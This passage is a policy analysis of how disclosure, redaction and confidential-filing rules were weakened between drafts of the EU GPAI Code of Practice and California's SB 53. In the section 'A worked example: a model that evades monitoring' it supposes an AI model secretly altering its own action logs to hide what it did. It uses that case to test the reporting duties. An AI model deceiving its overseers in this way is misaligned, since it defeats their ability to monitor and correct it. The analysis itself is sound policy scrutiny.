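Microsoft tried again on 8 April, after the end-of-March deadline for participants' final comments. It sent the German economy ministry another paper, the five-page *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, which welcomed the draft's closer fit with the Act but asked the drafters to "remove or revise" items that went beyond the Act and involved trade secrets. This time Microsoft proposed replacement wording. A developer would describe the "key impacts to model behavior or capabilities" of its design choices, rather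 than where the architecture departs from the standard. It would report the size of its data in ranges, and would not have to describe how it had generated synthetic data or how much computation the model needed to run.

The first proposal was the most interesting. A regulator concerned with risk needs to know what an unusual design does, but may not need to know how it works. However, the developer would be reporting its own conclusion about the effects, and the AI Office would have less information to check it against.

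The final *Code of Practice* (2025), published on 10 July, did not adopt Microsoft's wording. It no longer mentions departures from standard architecture, but it requires developers of models with systemic risk to keep a detailed description of the architecture for the AI Office. That description would be hard to write without covering the architecture's unusual features. The form still has items for the size of the data, the methods for generating synthetic data and the computation needed to run a model.

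Microsoft had a fair legal point on that last item, because the Act's provision on computing resources concerns training. But the drafters had placed the item under energy consumption, and the Act covers a model's energy consumption.

### Publishing safety frameworks and model reports

The public had more at stake in the second half of the Code, which applies only to models with systemic risk. The first draft of this half included a duty to publish, which the drafters weakened in every later version.

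The first draft required developers to publish their model reports. The drafters explained their later changes in notes attached to the second draft. Developers had told them that publishing the reports was "overly burdensome" and went beyond the Act. In response, the drafters wrote, "we eased disclosure requirements", allowing companies to redact sensitive commercial information where the benefit to society was minimal. They also accepted model cards or system cards, the summaries that developers typically publish with a new model, in place of a redacted report. Their explanation is more specific than the California committee's explanation of the changes to SB 53, because it links particular changes to a particular objection.

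The second draft would nonetheless have required developers to publish, "at a minimum", their frameworks and their model reports or similar documents. They could redact information if publishing it would "substantially increase systemic risk", for example by showing how to defeat a safeguard, or if it would divulge sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". A company could not rely on commercial sensitivity alone, because information valuable to a rival might still be important enough for the public to read.

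The drafters also suggested that companies publish a new framework within 15 working days of sending it to the AI Office, and a model's report within five days of releasing the model. The AI Office would get the unredacted framework within five business days of any update, and the model report by the time the model went on the market.

In their joint February paper, the developers acknowledged the "flexibility" of the new redaction clause but argued that parts of the public transparency commitment remained outside the Act and raised confidentiality and security concerns. They said the drafters should remove whatever had no "tangible safety benefits".

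The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) moved towards this position. Developers would publish information relevant to the public's understanding of systemic risks where others needed it to assess and reduce those risks. The final text in July kept a similar condition. A developer publishes its framework and model reports only if, and only as far as, this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. It publishes them in summarised form and may remove material to keep its safeguards effective or to protect sensitive commercial information.

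The final text is weaker for public readers than the second draft in three ways. A developer can conclude that publication is unnecessary and publish nothing. If it does publish, a summary is enough, as it is for risk assessments under SB 53. The developer also no longer has to weigh its commercial interest against the benefit to society before removing information, which makes the clause looser than SB 1047's "reasonably necessary" test. "Sensitive commercial information" is also broader than trade secrets and could include a launch plan or an embarrassing test result.

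The developer first decides whether publication is necessary, although the AI Office, which has had enforcement powers since August 2026, could disagree. There is a strong case for publishing when outsiders might find a risk that the developer has missed, but a developer unaware of a risk is badly placed to see that it needs their help.

The joint paper's request is close to the final condition, since both tie publication to a safety benefit. By then the drafters also faced other pressure. Twelve European digital associations had called the third draft an "encouraging" but insufficient step and complained about its reporting obligations, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. Meta's chief lobbyist had said the company would not sign without significant changes.

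The US government's Mission to the EU also sent the Commission a letter in April, and a Commission spokesperson confirmed receiving it. Corporate Europe Observatory, citing Bloomberg, says the Mission called the Code excessively burdensome and pushed for a pause in implementing the AI Act. Neither that account nor Kroet's mentions trade secrets or publication. The letter is evidence of diplomatic pressure on the Code as a whole, but too little to attribute the wording of one clause to it.

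Industry reactions to the final text were mixed. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, welcomed its improvements, particularly its "protections of trade secrets", as Agence Europe's *BSA on Improvements to the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) reports. Google said it would sign but remained worried about "requirements that expose trade secrets". These reactions are compatible because the drafters had made large concessions on public disclosure but smaller ones on what the AI Office could demand.

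### Objections from civil society and Parliament

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group, took part in three of the working groups and criticised the third draft for undermining transparency. It said developers had to disclose only "contact details" to the public. This was true of the documentation rules, which required a developer to publish an address where the AI Office and downstream companies could request information, but not the information itself. However, the second draft had not required developers to publish the documentation either. The changes to frameworks and model reports reduced public access to information much more.

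The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said that the Code should reflect the interests of people who use AI products or are subject to them.

Seven members of the European Parliament, all former lead negotiators on the AI Act for their committees or political groups, wrote to Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen about the third draft. They were alarmed that assessing and reducing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Corporate Europe Observatory counts eight current and former members among the critics.

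Their objection also affects disclosure for reasons unrelated to trade secrets. If a developer does not have to assess its model for large-scale discrimination, its model report can omit the subject, and the AI Office will learn no more about it than the public does. Google and Microsoft had both asked for discrimination to become an optional risk, and the drafters moved it to the optional list in March. This change probably removed more information about that risk than all the edits to the redaction clause.

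### Can a well-informed regulator replace the public?

The best defence of the final Code is that the public doesn't need to read safety documents if a competent regulator can. The AI Office receives the framework and the model reports without commercial redactions. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, notes that a developer must provide the report before placing a model on the market. Officials can question the company about it. Article 78 binds them to confidentiality, so rivals and attackers should learn nothing from them. On this view, publication adds risk and very little scrutiny, since few people could judge an evaluation of a model's ability to help with a cyberattack.

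This arrangement is better than the one Anthropic proposed for SB 1047, under which the state would have seen only what the company published. It also answers most of the trade-secret objection.

But this defence depends on the regulator seeing everything, which the Code does not quite ensure. The AI Office routinely receives safety frameworks and model reports, but it has to request the Model Documentation Form item by item, with a reason for each. Companies objected to publication and also resisted giving the regulator access to technical details. If confidential access is what justifies telling the public less, a company that also wants to withhold its training steps from the AI Office undermines its own case. It could reply that government offices suffer leaks and break-ins too. That is true, but it is more a reason to improve security at the AI Office than to make the form less detailed.

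Independent evaluators could offer another check, since they might examine a model closely without publishing its secrets. The second draft would have given them extensive access to models. In their joint paper, the developers called this a "red line" because of the risks to security and intellectual property. They proposed limiting evaluators to the kind of interface customers use and asked that evaluators not be allowed to publish their results. Microsoft was still objecting to compulsory external assessment in April, so the drafters had not conceded the point in the third draft.

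Publication also allows outside scrutiny, which confidential filing does not. In the second draft, the drafters justified publication as a way to help "the public and external researchers" understand and reduce systemic risks, because the science of assessing them is young. A regulator can check whether a company followed its own method, but other researchers are more likely to discover that the method is wrong, and they have to read it to do so. If the public version is a short summary written by the developer, nobody outside the AI Office can tell whether its officials read the full report carefully or overlooked its flaws.

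## SB 53 in July 2025: requests for wider redactions

On 8 July 2025, two days before the EU published its final Code, Senator Wiener amended SB 53 to require large developers to publish three kinds of safety document, which they could redact on five grounds. The Senate had already passed the bill 37–0 as a measure about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Trade groups told legislators that the grounds for redaction were too narrow and the documents too detailed. The redaction clause already covered most but not quite all of the dangers they described.

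Encode AI (2025), an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, said the amendments codified voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. In a letter of 7 August, Encode AI (2025) and the other sponsors added that the requirements were minimal compared with what companies already did. If so, the trade-secret argument is weaker, because information a company has already published is not secret. But the commitments were only general, and much of the dispute was about detail.

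### The disclosure duties

The duties applied to developers that had trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 16 July, sets out the new text and further amendments that Wiener had agreed to.

| Document | Text of 8 July | Amendments of 16 July |
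|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Published; describes nine topics "in specific detail" | Adds the thresholds at which the developer considers a model dangerous, and what it will do when a model reaches one |
| Transparency report | Published with each new or substantially modified model; gives the results of risk assessments and of checks on safeguards | Adds why the evidence supports the results, and the reasons for every release rather than only for dangerous ones |
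| Internal-use risk assessment | Published on a schedule the developer sets | Extended to dangerous capabilities |
| Incident report | Sent to the Attorney General within 15 days | Adds a 24-hour warning to a suitable authority if lives are in danger |
| Audit report | None | Yearly from 2030; the Attorney General gets a high-level summary |

Most of the amendments increased what developers had to disclose. The committee wanted developers to publish their thresholds so that outside experts could test models against them and check the developers' accounts. It also limited the duties to companies with more than $100 million in yearly revenue, a figure Anthropic had used in a transparency proposal that month.

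The duty to publish internal-use risk assessments was the most far-reaching. Through it, the public would have learned about the dangers of models that a developer had not released and might never release. The committee reasoned that the most serious risks may emerge well before a model goes on sale.

A trade-secret objection would also have been strongest against this duty, because an assessment of an unreleased model can show rivals what a company is about to offer. But none of the objections the committee quoted mentions the duty, and neither do the two trade-group letters from August discussed below. Legislators still moved the assessments to confidential filing in September.

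The July amendments also exempted incident reports, employees' reports and audit summaries from California's Public Records Act. The trade groups had not asked for this either, at least in the passages the committee quoted.

### The redaction clause

The 8 July text included the redaction clause, and the committee did not change it. Wiener presented the clause as a protection for business, saying in his statement to the committee that developers would publish their frameworks "in redacted form to protect intellectual property".

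The clause applied when a developer "publishes documents" under the bill's transparency section, so a developer could redact its safety framework, transparency reports and internal-use assessments. It had no similar permission to redact an incident report to the Attorney General.

Each redaction had to be "necessary" to protect a listed interest. The standard in SB 1047 had been "reasonably necessary", so the new wording appeared stricter, though a court might have read the two the same way. The developer initially decided whether a redaction met the standard, and needed nobody's approval. The Attorney General could presumably have sued over an excessive redaction as a failure to publish, but had no right to see the original and so would have had trouble recognising one.

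The penalties were also mild. An unknowing violation that endangered nobody would have cost the developer at most $10,000, or nothing if it was a first violation and the developer corrected it within 30 days of being told. A developer that knowingly redacted too much, again without endangering anyone, risked a penalty of up to $100,000. For companies with revenue above $100 million, these sums would have mattered less than the embarrassment of being sued.

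The clause listed five grounds:

- the developer's trade secrets
- the developer's cybersecurity
- public safety
- the national security of the United States
- compliance with any federal or state law

Public safety is the broadest of these grounds for redaction, and could cover almost any passage that would help someone misuse a model. The trade secrets ground refers only to "the large developer's trade secrets", so it is unclear whether a developer could have used it to redact secret test questions that an outside testing firm owned and licensed to several developers.

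A developer that redacted something had to describe the "character and justification" of the redaction in the published document. It had to do so only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", so the explanation did not have to reveal the secret itself.

Suppose that a developer tests whether its model will help someone make a biological weapon, and finds some prompts that get past the safeguards. A compliant notice in its transparency report might read:

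> We have redacted two paragraphs to protect public safety. They contain prompts that defeated the model's safeguards during testing, and readers could use those prompts to obtain dangerous instructions.

The reader does not see the prompts but learns that the safeguards failed in testing, which is probably more important. A notice that read only "redacted for confidentiality" would not comply, because it wouldn't describe the missing material or give one of the five grounds. If revealing even the existence of working prompts were dangerous, the developer could simply cite public safety and say that it had removed two paragraphs about safeguards.

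Finally, the developer had to keep the unredacted text for five years, the period Anthropic had suggested for SB 1047.

### The request for broader grounds

The California Chamber of Commerce wrote to Wiener on behalf of a coalition that took an "oppose unless amended" position. The committee listed the Computer & Communications Industry Association, the Insights Association and TechNet under the same position. Most of the passages the committee quoted concern which developers the bill should cover and how it defined catastrophic risk. The request about redactions is one sentence in a list of additional considerations near the end.

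The coalition hoped legislators would broaden redactions "beyond trade secrets and cybersecurity information", for example to "other confidential or proprietary information". The clause also already allowed redactions for public safety, national security and legal compliance, which this description omits. The change would therefore have affected only confidential information that was not the developer's trade secret, not dangerous to publish and not protected by law.

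Some of that information deserves protection, such as the testing firm's questions or anything a developer has promised a customer or supplier to keep private. But legislators could have covered these cases by extending the clause to other companies' trade secrets. "Confidential" is much broader, because a company can make almost any document confidential by deciding to treat it that way. For example, a record of staff objecting to a release would certainly be confidential, but it might not qualify as a trade secret because it might have little value to a competitor.

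The proposal resembles the EU Code's reference to "sensitive commercial information". However, the EU's AI Office receives the full safety documents, while a wider redaction clause in SB 53 would have kept the information from the state as well as the public.

### The request for less detail

The coalition put more effort into arguing that the documents themselves should contain less information. It objected to describing tests and safeguards "in specific detail."

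One concern was that a developer might become tied to the methods in its published framework even after finding better ones. The bill had largely addressed this by letting developers change their frameworks at any time, provided they published the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. This requirement adds some work but does not stop a company from adopting a better safeguard.

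The coalition's other reason was security. It compared the duty to describe cybersecurity practices to a bank posting its camera locations, its guards' protocols and the times when it empties the vault. SB 53 had a redaction clause, without which this would be a good argument. Under that clause, the bank could have blacked out the camera locations because publishing them would endanger its security, but it would still have had to say that it had cameras and was withholding their locations.

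A weaker version of the argument still holds. A developer would have had to write a detailed description, decide which parts were dangerous and justify each redaction, when it could have written a general description instead. It might also miss something dangerous, because attackers can combine details that seem harmless separately, and a company cannot take back a document once it is online. These reasons support caution about cybersecurity, but they give much less support to vagueness about, say, the level of risk at which a company would refuse to release a model.

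A general description also has no marked gaps for readers to notice, and investigators may later have no fuller version to request.

The coalition also asked legislators to drop the transparency reports and let developers rely on their existing model cards. Under this proposal, the law would require only "a high-level summary of evaluations" and a note of any outside assessments.

The committee's analysis contains evidence for both sides of this question. It quotes a model card in which Google disclosed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks, and a similar document in which OpenAI said its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats. Companies were therefore already publishing some serious findings voluntarily. But the committee also found that model cards varied widely in detail, so one model could look safer than another only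 because its developer had disclosed less.

The coalition's version would also have left out several items that model cards need not contain. The July text required developers to explain why they had decided to release a model, how much access outside testers had received, and whether the developer had restricted what those testers could tell the public or officials. It is hard to see how the existence of such restrictions could be a trade secret, and knowing about them helps anyone decide how far to trust an outside assessment.

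### Objections to the notices and the reports

Chamber of Progress, another technology trade group, opposed the bill outright. Unlike the coalition, it addressed the duty to explain redactions. It acknowledged that developers could redact their reports but argued that describing the "character and justification" of the redacted material might still expose "business-sensitive strategies or vulnerabilities".

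The clause already let a developer shorten its explanation of a redaction as far as necessary to keep a vulnerability secure or to protect a strategy that qualified as a trade secret. A developer could not redact a strategy that was merely sensitive, so Chamber of Progress was really objecting to the list of grounds for redaction.

The clause left one problem unsolved. A rival might infer from a redaction under a heading about, for instance, autonomous hacking that the company had made progress there, however little the notice disclosed. The developer could reduce this risk by grouping sensitive passages together, but probably not remove it.

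Chamber of Progress also criticised the bill for using a $100 million compute-cost threshold. The July text had no such threshold, so the group may have reused comments on an earlier draft. This calls for some caution about the letter's account of the bill, although the group quotes the right clause on the notices.

The Consumer Technology Association (2025), which represents more than 1,200 companies, asked Governor Newsom on 12 August to veto the bill if it reached him unchanged. It cited "competitive risks" from the timing and scope of transparency reports. Timing is a fair concern, because the bill required developers to publish by the day of release, when rivals would be most interested. But the association did not say which information would harm its members or why the trade-secret ground would not protect it.

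On 21 August, the Business Software Alliance (2025) told the Assembly Appropriations Committee that published frameworks might become "a roadmap for bad actors to exploit". Its six-page letter does not mention the redaction clause, a serious omission because the clause allowed developers to remove the passages that would make such a roadmap useful. The alliance could have argued that the clause was too weak or too risky to rely on, but its letter reads as though developers would have to publish everything.

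### Auditors and employees

The alliance had a better argument about audits. From 2030, an outside auditor would have had access to all material a developer produced to comply with the act, and to anything else reasonably necessary. The alliance warned that this could include trade secrets and that access to the AI system itself might create security problems. The redaction clause did not address these concerns because it applied only to published documents.

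Developers would still have had some protection. They would have hired the auditors themselves, so they could presumably have required secrecy in the contract. Under the whistleblower provisions, the contract could not have stopped an auditor from reporting a catastrophic risk to state or federal authorities, but it could have stopped the auditor from talking to a competitor. The auditor's full report would have stayed with the developer.

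The alliance also complained that the bill did not protect trade secrets in the summary sent to the Attorney General. This was wrong about the most likely routes to public disclosure, because the amendments of 16 July exempted the summaries from records requests and barred the Attorney General from revealing trade secrets in the yearly public report. The amendments did let the Attorney General share summaries with the legislature, the governor and other agencies, without expressly requiring those recipients to keep them confidential. A sentence extending the protection to those recipients would have closed this gap without removing the audits.

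The California Chamber of Commerce's coalition also thought that employees might abuse the whistleblower protections and harm a developer's trade secrets, intellectual property or reputation, but it was still exploring ways to prevent this. As under SB 1047, the protected reports could go only to officials or people inside the company, and the July amendments also exempted them from public records requests. An accurate report that a company is creating a catastrophic risk will probably damage its reputation, but that is a poor reason to discourage the report.

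### Letters from the developers

OpenAI's main public intervention that summer was an 11 August letter to Newsom from its chief global affairs officer, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). Lehane asked California to treat developers as complying with the state's requirements if they signed a parallel framework such as the EU Code, or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. He did not name SB 53 or mention confidentiality, redactions or trade secrets.

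His proposal could still have kept more from the public than a wider redaction clause. The EU Code requires publication only under certain conditions and accepts summaries, and a federal testing agreement might involve no publication. OpenAI had announced that it would sign the Code and had committed to federal evaluations of its models, so it would probably have qualified without having to publish anything under California law. *What They Are Saying*, a September press release from Senator Scott Wiener, contrasts the disclosures that companies make privately to a government agency in the EU with the less detailed but public disclosures that SB 53 requires.

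Lehane argued that national bodies, unlike states, can carry out tests that need sensitive information and security expertise. He was probably right, but SB 53 called for developers to publish the results of their own tests, not for California to test models. A year later, OpenAI was asking the state for more regulation, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

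Google, Meta and Microsoft do not appear in the committee's list of supporters and opponents, and none of them seems to have published a letter on the July text. Project Liberty reports in its newsletter that Wiener wrote to Google, Meta and OpenAI in July to ask for their views, and that most industry executives stayed neutral in public.

Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Business Software Alliance, so its letter is indirect evidence of their concerns, but weak evidence because the alliance has about 40 members with different interests. The California Chamber of Commerce's coalition also acknowledged "competing viewpoints in industry" on parts of the bill. The public letters therefore show what trade groups wanted from the redaction clause, but not whether any of these four companies wanted the same.

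### The working group's report

Both sides appealed to the experts whom Newsom had asked for advice after vetoing SB 1047. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) set out the group's principles on 17 June and did not endorse any bill.

The coalition quoted two sentences from the report to support its request for less detail. According to those sentences, developers can publish general details about risks without undermining security, but should disclose "specific details about concrete vulnerabilities" carefully, after warning the companies that can fix them.

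This supports the coalition on the narrow point that a developer should not post an unfixed weakness on its website. But the July text called for practices, procedures and results, and let developers redact anything that endangered security. The quoted sentences also describe the warning as a step "prior to broader disclosure", so they are about when to publish a vulnerability. The redaction clause gave developers more latitude, since it set no date for publishing what they had withheld.

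Other parts of the report count against the coalition's position. Bommasani and colleagues write that transparency begins with "requirements on industry to publish information about their systems". They list safety and security practices and pre-deployment testing among the areas where information is lacking. The bill's sponsors quoted another passage, which describes transparency about pre-deployment assessments as "vital", partly because people may take such assessments as assurances of safety. That is a good reason to publish enough of an assessment for readers to judge it.

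The committee also stretched the report's position on outside evaluation. It justified yearly audits by quoting the working group's view that third-party assessment is "essential". But the working group valued outside evaluation because thousands of people with different backgrounds could take part, free of commercial ties to the developer. SB 53's auditor would have been a single firm, paid by the developer, checking mainly whether the developer had followed its own framework. Such an audit is useful, but it differs from what the quoted passage describes. The report also recorded concerns that the field lacked standards and mature evaluators, the same objection that the Business Software Alliance and the Consumer Technology Association raised. The committee responded by delaying the first audits until 2030.

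The case for publishing internal-use assessments also drew on the report. The committee quoted a passage in which the working group warned that capable models might deceive the people overseeing them and argued that oversight should therefore extend to a company's internal testing. A confidential report to a regulator could address that concern without publication.

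## SB 53 in September 2025: what left public view

Legislators rewrote SB 53 twice in the first week of September 2025. On 2 September they deleted the audit requirements and raised the revenue threshold for large developers, and on 5 September they replaced most of the disclosure duties. They barely changed the redaction clause, so developers gained no new grounds for withholding part of a published document. But the published documents could now contain less information, and one of them would no longer be public.

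The redaction clause still listed five grounds and required each redaction to be "necessary" and explained. The only edit replaced "large developer" with "frontier developer", because smaller developers now also had to publish some information. The Assembly passed the new text by 59 votes to 7 on 12 September and the Senate accepted it the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

The table compares the signed law with the 17 July version, which included the changes the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made after its July hearing.

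| Subject | Text of 17 July | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Describes ten topics "in specific detail" | Describes how the developer "approaches" ten topics |
| Transparency report | Gives the results of risk assessments and the reasons for releasing the model | Gives summaries of the assessments and their results |
| Outside testers | Report covers their access, their independence and any limits on what they may disclose | Report summarises the extent of their involvement |
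| Internal-use risk assessment | Developer publishes it | Developer sends a summary to the Office of Emergency Services in confidence |
| Theft of model weights | Developer always reports it | Developer reports it only if it leads to death or injury |
| Audit | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors, advisers and board members | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
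| Redaction clause | Five grounds, a duty to explain and five-year retention | The same |

### The published documents

The change from "in specific detail" to "approaches" matters most for thresholds, the levels of capability at which a developer considers a model dangerous. The July text would have required a developer to publish its thresholds, explain how it would tell whether a model had reached one, and say what it would do in each case. The signed law requires it to describe how it approaches "defining and assessing thresholds". A developer could now argue, as it could not have under the July text, that it complies by explaining how it sets thresholds without stating what they are. A court might disagree, since the act must be read liberally to serve its purposes.

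A developer's framework no longer has to cover how far outsiders could reproduce its assessments, or whether the developer could promptly shut down the copies of a model it controls. Legislators added other topics, mostly about company procedure, such as how the developer uses international standards and how it reviews risk assessments before using a model extensively inside the company. They also required developers to review the framework every year and apply it to all their frontier models, whereas the July text had let them exclude models they considered incapable of posing a material catastrophic risk. These additions are improvements, but readers will learn more from them about how a company makes decisions than about what its tests measure.

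The transparency report lost more. Suppose a developer runs five tests of whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen, and the model does worryingly well on two. Under the July text, the developer would have had to report the results, explain why they supported its conclusion about the risk, and describe the tests' limitations when giving its reasons for the release. Under the signed law, it might write only that some tests showed increased capability but that it judged the overall risk acceptable. The act forbids materially misleading statements, so the summary could not claim that the model had failed all five tests, but in September legislators exempted good-faith statements that are reasonable in the circumstances.

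Summaries also weaken the redaction clause without changing its wording, because a developer that leaves a test result out of a summary does not have to explain the omission or keep the original.

The committee said the September changes involved "simplifying disclosure requirements". Legislators also changed the bill's findings. They deleted a July warning that "a significant information asymmetry can develop" between companies and the public, and added a statement that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary. That statement fits awkwardly with a law that lets each developer decide what its summaries include.

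A company that trains a frontier model but has revenue of $500 million or less must now publish a short report giving its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. The report need not mention risk. This duty is new for companies with revenue below $100 million, which the July text exempted entirely. Companies between the two figures have much lighter duties than before, because the framework and risk summary requirements no longer apply to them.

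### Internal-use assessments

The July version of SB 53 required developers to publish any assessment of catastrophic risk or dangerous capabilities arising from their internal use of models. The September version instead requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, normally every three months, and the public cannot request these summaries.

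Senator Wiener mentioned the change at a hearing on 11 September, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). He said the models concerned had not yet been released, and later listed the confidential route and trade-secret redactions among the bill's protections for innovation.

There is a good case for confidentiality here, since even a redacted assessment might reveal to rivals that an unreleased model exists. A duty to publish every assessment also gives companies a reason to write fewer or blander ones. The July text covered "any assessment", so a company that wrote none would have had nothing to publish.

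But confidential filing is a good substitute for publication only if someone in government reads the document and can act on it. The signed law is weak on both points:

- The Office must review incident reports from developers, but the act does not require it to review the internal-use summaries.
- The Office may forward incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. The summaries are not on that list, and the Office must restrict them to staff with "a specific need to know".
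- The Office's yearly report covers only critical safety incidents, so the summaries need not reach the public even in anonymised form.

The Attorney General, the only official who can sue under the act, has no express right to see the summaries. The Office could perhaps treat the Attorney General's staff as "personnel" who need to know, but that term may cover only the Office's own employees.

The EU's arrangement is considerably stronger than California's. Both give officials safety information that the public cannot see, but the EU's AI Office receives the full safety documents, while California's officials receive only the developer's own summary.

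### Incidents, employees and outside testers

Developers report critical safety incidents to the state in confidence, so narrowing the definition of an incident reduces what officials learn. The July text required developers to report any unauthorised access to a model's weights, but the signed law requires a report only if the access leads to death or bodily injury. A thief could hold stolen weights for years before anyone came to harm, and investigators might never connect the harm to the theft, so state officials may not learn of some very serious thefts.

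Legislators also deleted a reporting requirement that the committee had added in July, which would have applied when a model first reached one of the developer's danger thresholds. But they extended incident reporting to smaller frontier developers and required reports to include whether the incident involved internal use.

Another September addition could end some incident reporting to California. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then comply with the federal standard instead, which "does not need to require" any report to California. OpenAI's Chris Lehane had proposed a similar arrangement to Newsom in August, but this provision applies only to incident reporting and does not affect the published documents.

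The whistleblower provisions no longer protected contractors, freelancers, unpaid advisers, board members, or employees whose jobs do not involve the risk of critical safety incidents. The subject of a protected report also narrowed, from a catastrophic risk to a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from one. Reports that the developer has broken the act remain protected, and California's general whistleblower law still covers other employees who report violations. An engineer outside the safety team who reports a danger that breaks no law has less protection than before.

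Outside testers lost the most when legislators removed two provisions from the July text. The first prohibited developers from making contracts that stopped a testing firm from telling the Attorney General about a catastrophic risk. The second required the transparency report to disclose any restrictions on what testers could tell the public or officials. SB 53 now does not stop a developer from forbidding a testing firm to approach the state, nor does it require the developer to disclose the restriction in its published summary of the firm's involvement.

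### A worked example: a model that evades monitoring

Suppose a large developer uses an unreleased model internally to write software. On 1 March 2030, staff discover that the model has been altering the logs of its own actions, apparently to hide some of them. Nobody was testing for this behaviour, and it has caused no injuries. The company investigates, writes a catastrophic risk assessment and decides not to release the model. The company's next scheduled report on internal use is due on 31 March under either version of the law.

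| | Text of 17 July | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| The state | Incident report to the Attorney General by 16 March | Incident report to the Office of Emergency Services by 16 March, but only if the behaviour shows materially increased catastrophic risk; summary of the assessment by 31 March |
| The public | The assessment, with any redactions, by 31 March | Nothing about this company or model |
| An auditor | The full assessment, at the next yearly audit | There is no auditor |

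Under the July text, the company would have had to report the incident because the model had used deception outside a test to get around monitoring. The report could have been short, since the act requires only the date, a plain description and the reason the event qualifies. Outsiders would have learned much more from the published assessment. The company could have blacked out the technique the model used to alter the logs, but it would have had to say that it was withholding a technique, and why. Readers would have learned that a model in daily use at a major company had evaded monitoring, and could have asked whether other companies had checked for the same thing.

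Audits would have started later, perhaps not until early 2031. Auditors would have had to assess whether the company had followed its own framework, not whether the model was dangerous. But they could have read the unredacted assessment, and would have sent the Attorney General a high-level summary within 30 days of finishing the audit.

Under the signed law, the company first has to decide whether the behaviour "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The company could plausibly conclude that altered logs in a coding tool fall short of this and file no incident report. The Office of Emergency Services would still receive the summary of the assessment by the end of March. If the company did file an incident report, the public might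 see the event as part of an anonymised total in the Office's next yearly report.

If the company later released the model after all, its transparency report would have to summarise its assessments of the model's catastrophic risks. A careful company would probably mention the altered logs in that summary, but the act doesn't clearly require this, and by then the behaviour might be a year old.

If staff had found the same deceptive behaviour in a test designed to provoke it, neither version would have treated it as an incident in itself. The July text would still have required a report if the result meant that the model had reached one of the company's thresholds for the first time. The signed law requires no such report, so the state would learn of the behaviour only from the quarterly summary.

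### Who can read behind a redaction

The signed law gives no official the power to demand unredacted text. Developers must keep whatever they redact for five years, but the law does not specify who may ask to see it. The Office of Emergency Services also has no right to request the assessment behind a summary. By contrast, SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General request unredacted copies. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that provision in its September analysis but did not comment on the difference.

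SB 53 never contained this power, but the September amendments removed the nearest substitute, which was audits. The July text entitled auditors to "all materials produced to comply with this chapter", which would presumably have included the unredacted versions of published documents. Without the audits, no outsider has a right under the act to check whether a redaction is justified.

The Attorney General therefore has to rely on general powers. Like other heads of California's state departments, the Attorney General can subpoena documents in an investigation, and in a lawsuit each side can demand relevant documents from the other. The five-year retention rule makes these powers more useful, because a developer that destroyed a redacted passage within that time would be breaking the act.

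These powers are still a poor replacement for SB 1047's approach, which would have let an official routinely request the full text of every framework and compare them. An investigation normally starts with a suspicion, and officials will find it hard to spot a problem in a passage they cannot read. The company can also contest a subpoena in court, where it may argue that the material is a trade secret, and this could take months. A state office with limited staff will probably pursue such a dispute only when a case already looks serious.

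SB 53's public-records exemptions, unlike SB 1047's, do not cover unredacted frameworks or unredacted transparency reports, presumably because the state was never going to hold any. If the Attorney General obtained one, the state would have to protect it under general rules, such as those for investigation files. A developer would therefore have somewhat more reason to resist handing it over than under SB 1047.

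The Attorney General's best clue that a redaction is improper may be the explanation that accompanies it. For example, it would raise questions if a company cited trade secrets to justify removing a safety test's result. An employee could also give the missing passage to the Attorney General, and would be protected if they had reasonable cause to believe that the redaction broke the law. Neither of these helps much with a summary, which doesn't come with explanations of what was removed and may leave out a great deal without breaking any rule.

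### The trade groups' September letter

The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet wrote to Wiener again after the amendments of 5 September. They thanked him for reducing the detail required in the framework and for accepting summaries in the transparency reports. They still opposed the bill, and they asked for more than before on confidential information.

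In July, the California Chamber of Commerce's coalition had asked for more grounds for redaction. In September, the three groups questioned whether developers should have to redact at all. They argued that making developers justify each redaction was "less effective" than letting them withhold trade secrets, cybersecurity details and other confidential or proprietary information from the start.

This exemption would have changed the law more than a longer list of grounds for redaction, because a developer would have left the passage out with no visible gap to explain. It could also have cancelled some duties. For example, one of the framework's ten topics is how the developer secures unreleased model weights, and almost anything a company wrote on that topic would be cybersecurity information.

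Wiener and his colleagues did not adopt the proposal. But the groups had already gained much of what it would have given them on the transparency reports, because a developer can leave confidential details out of a summary without an exemption.

The groups also objected to the confidential summaries of internal-use assessments. They called the three-month schedule unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain the summaries from the Office of Emergency Services. They wrote that "without ironclad safeguards" the requirement could make people less safe.

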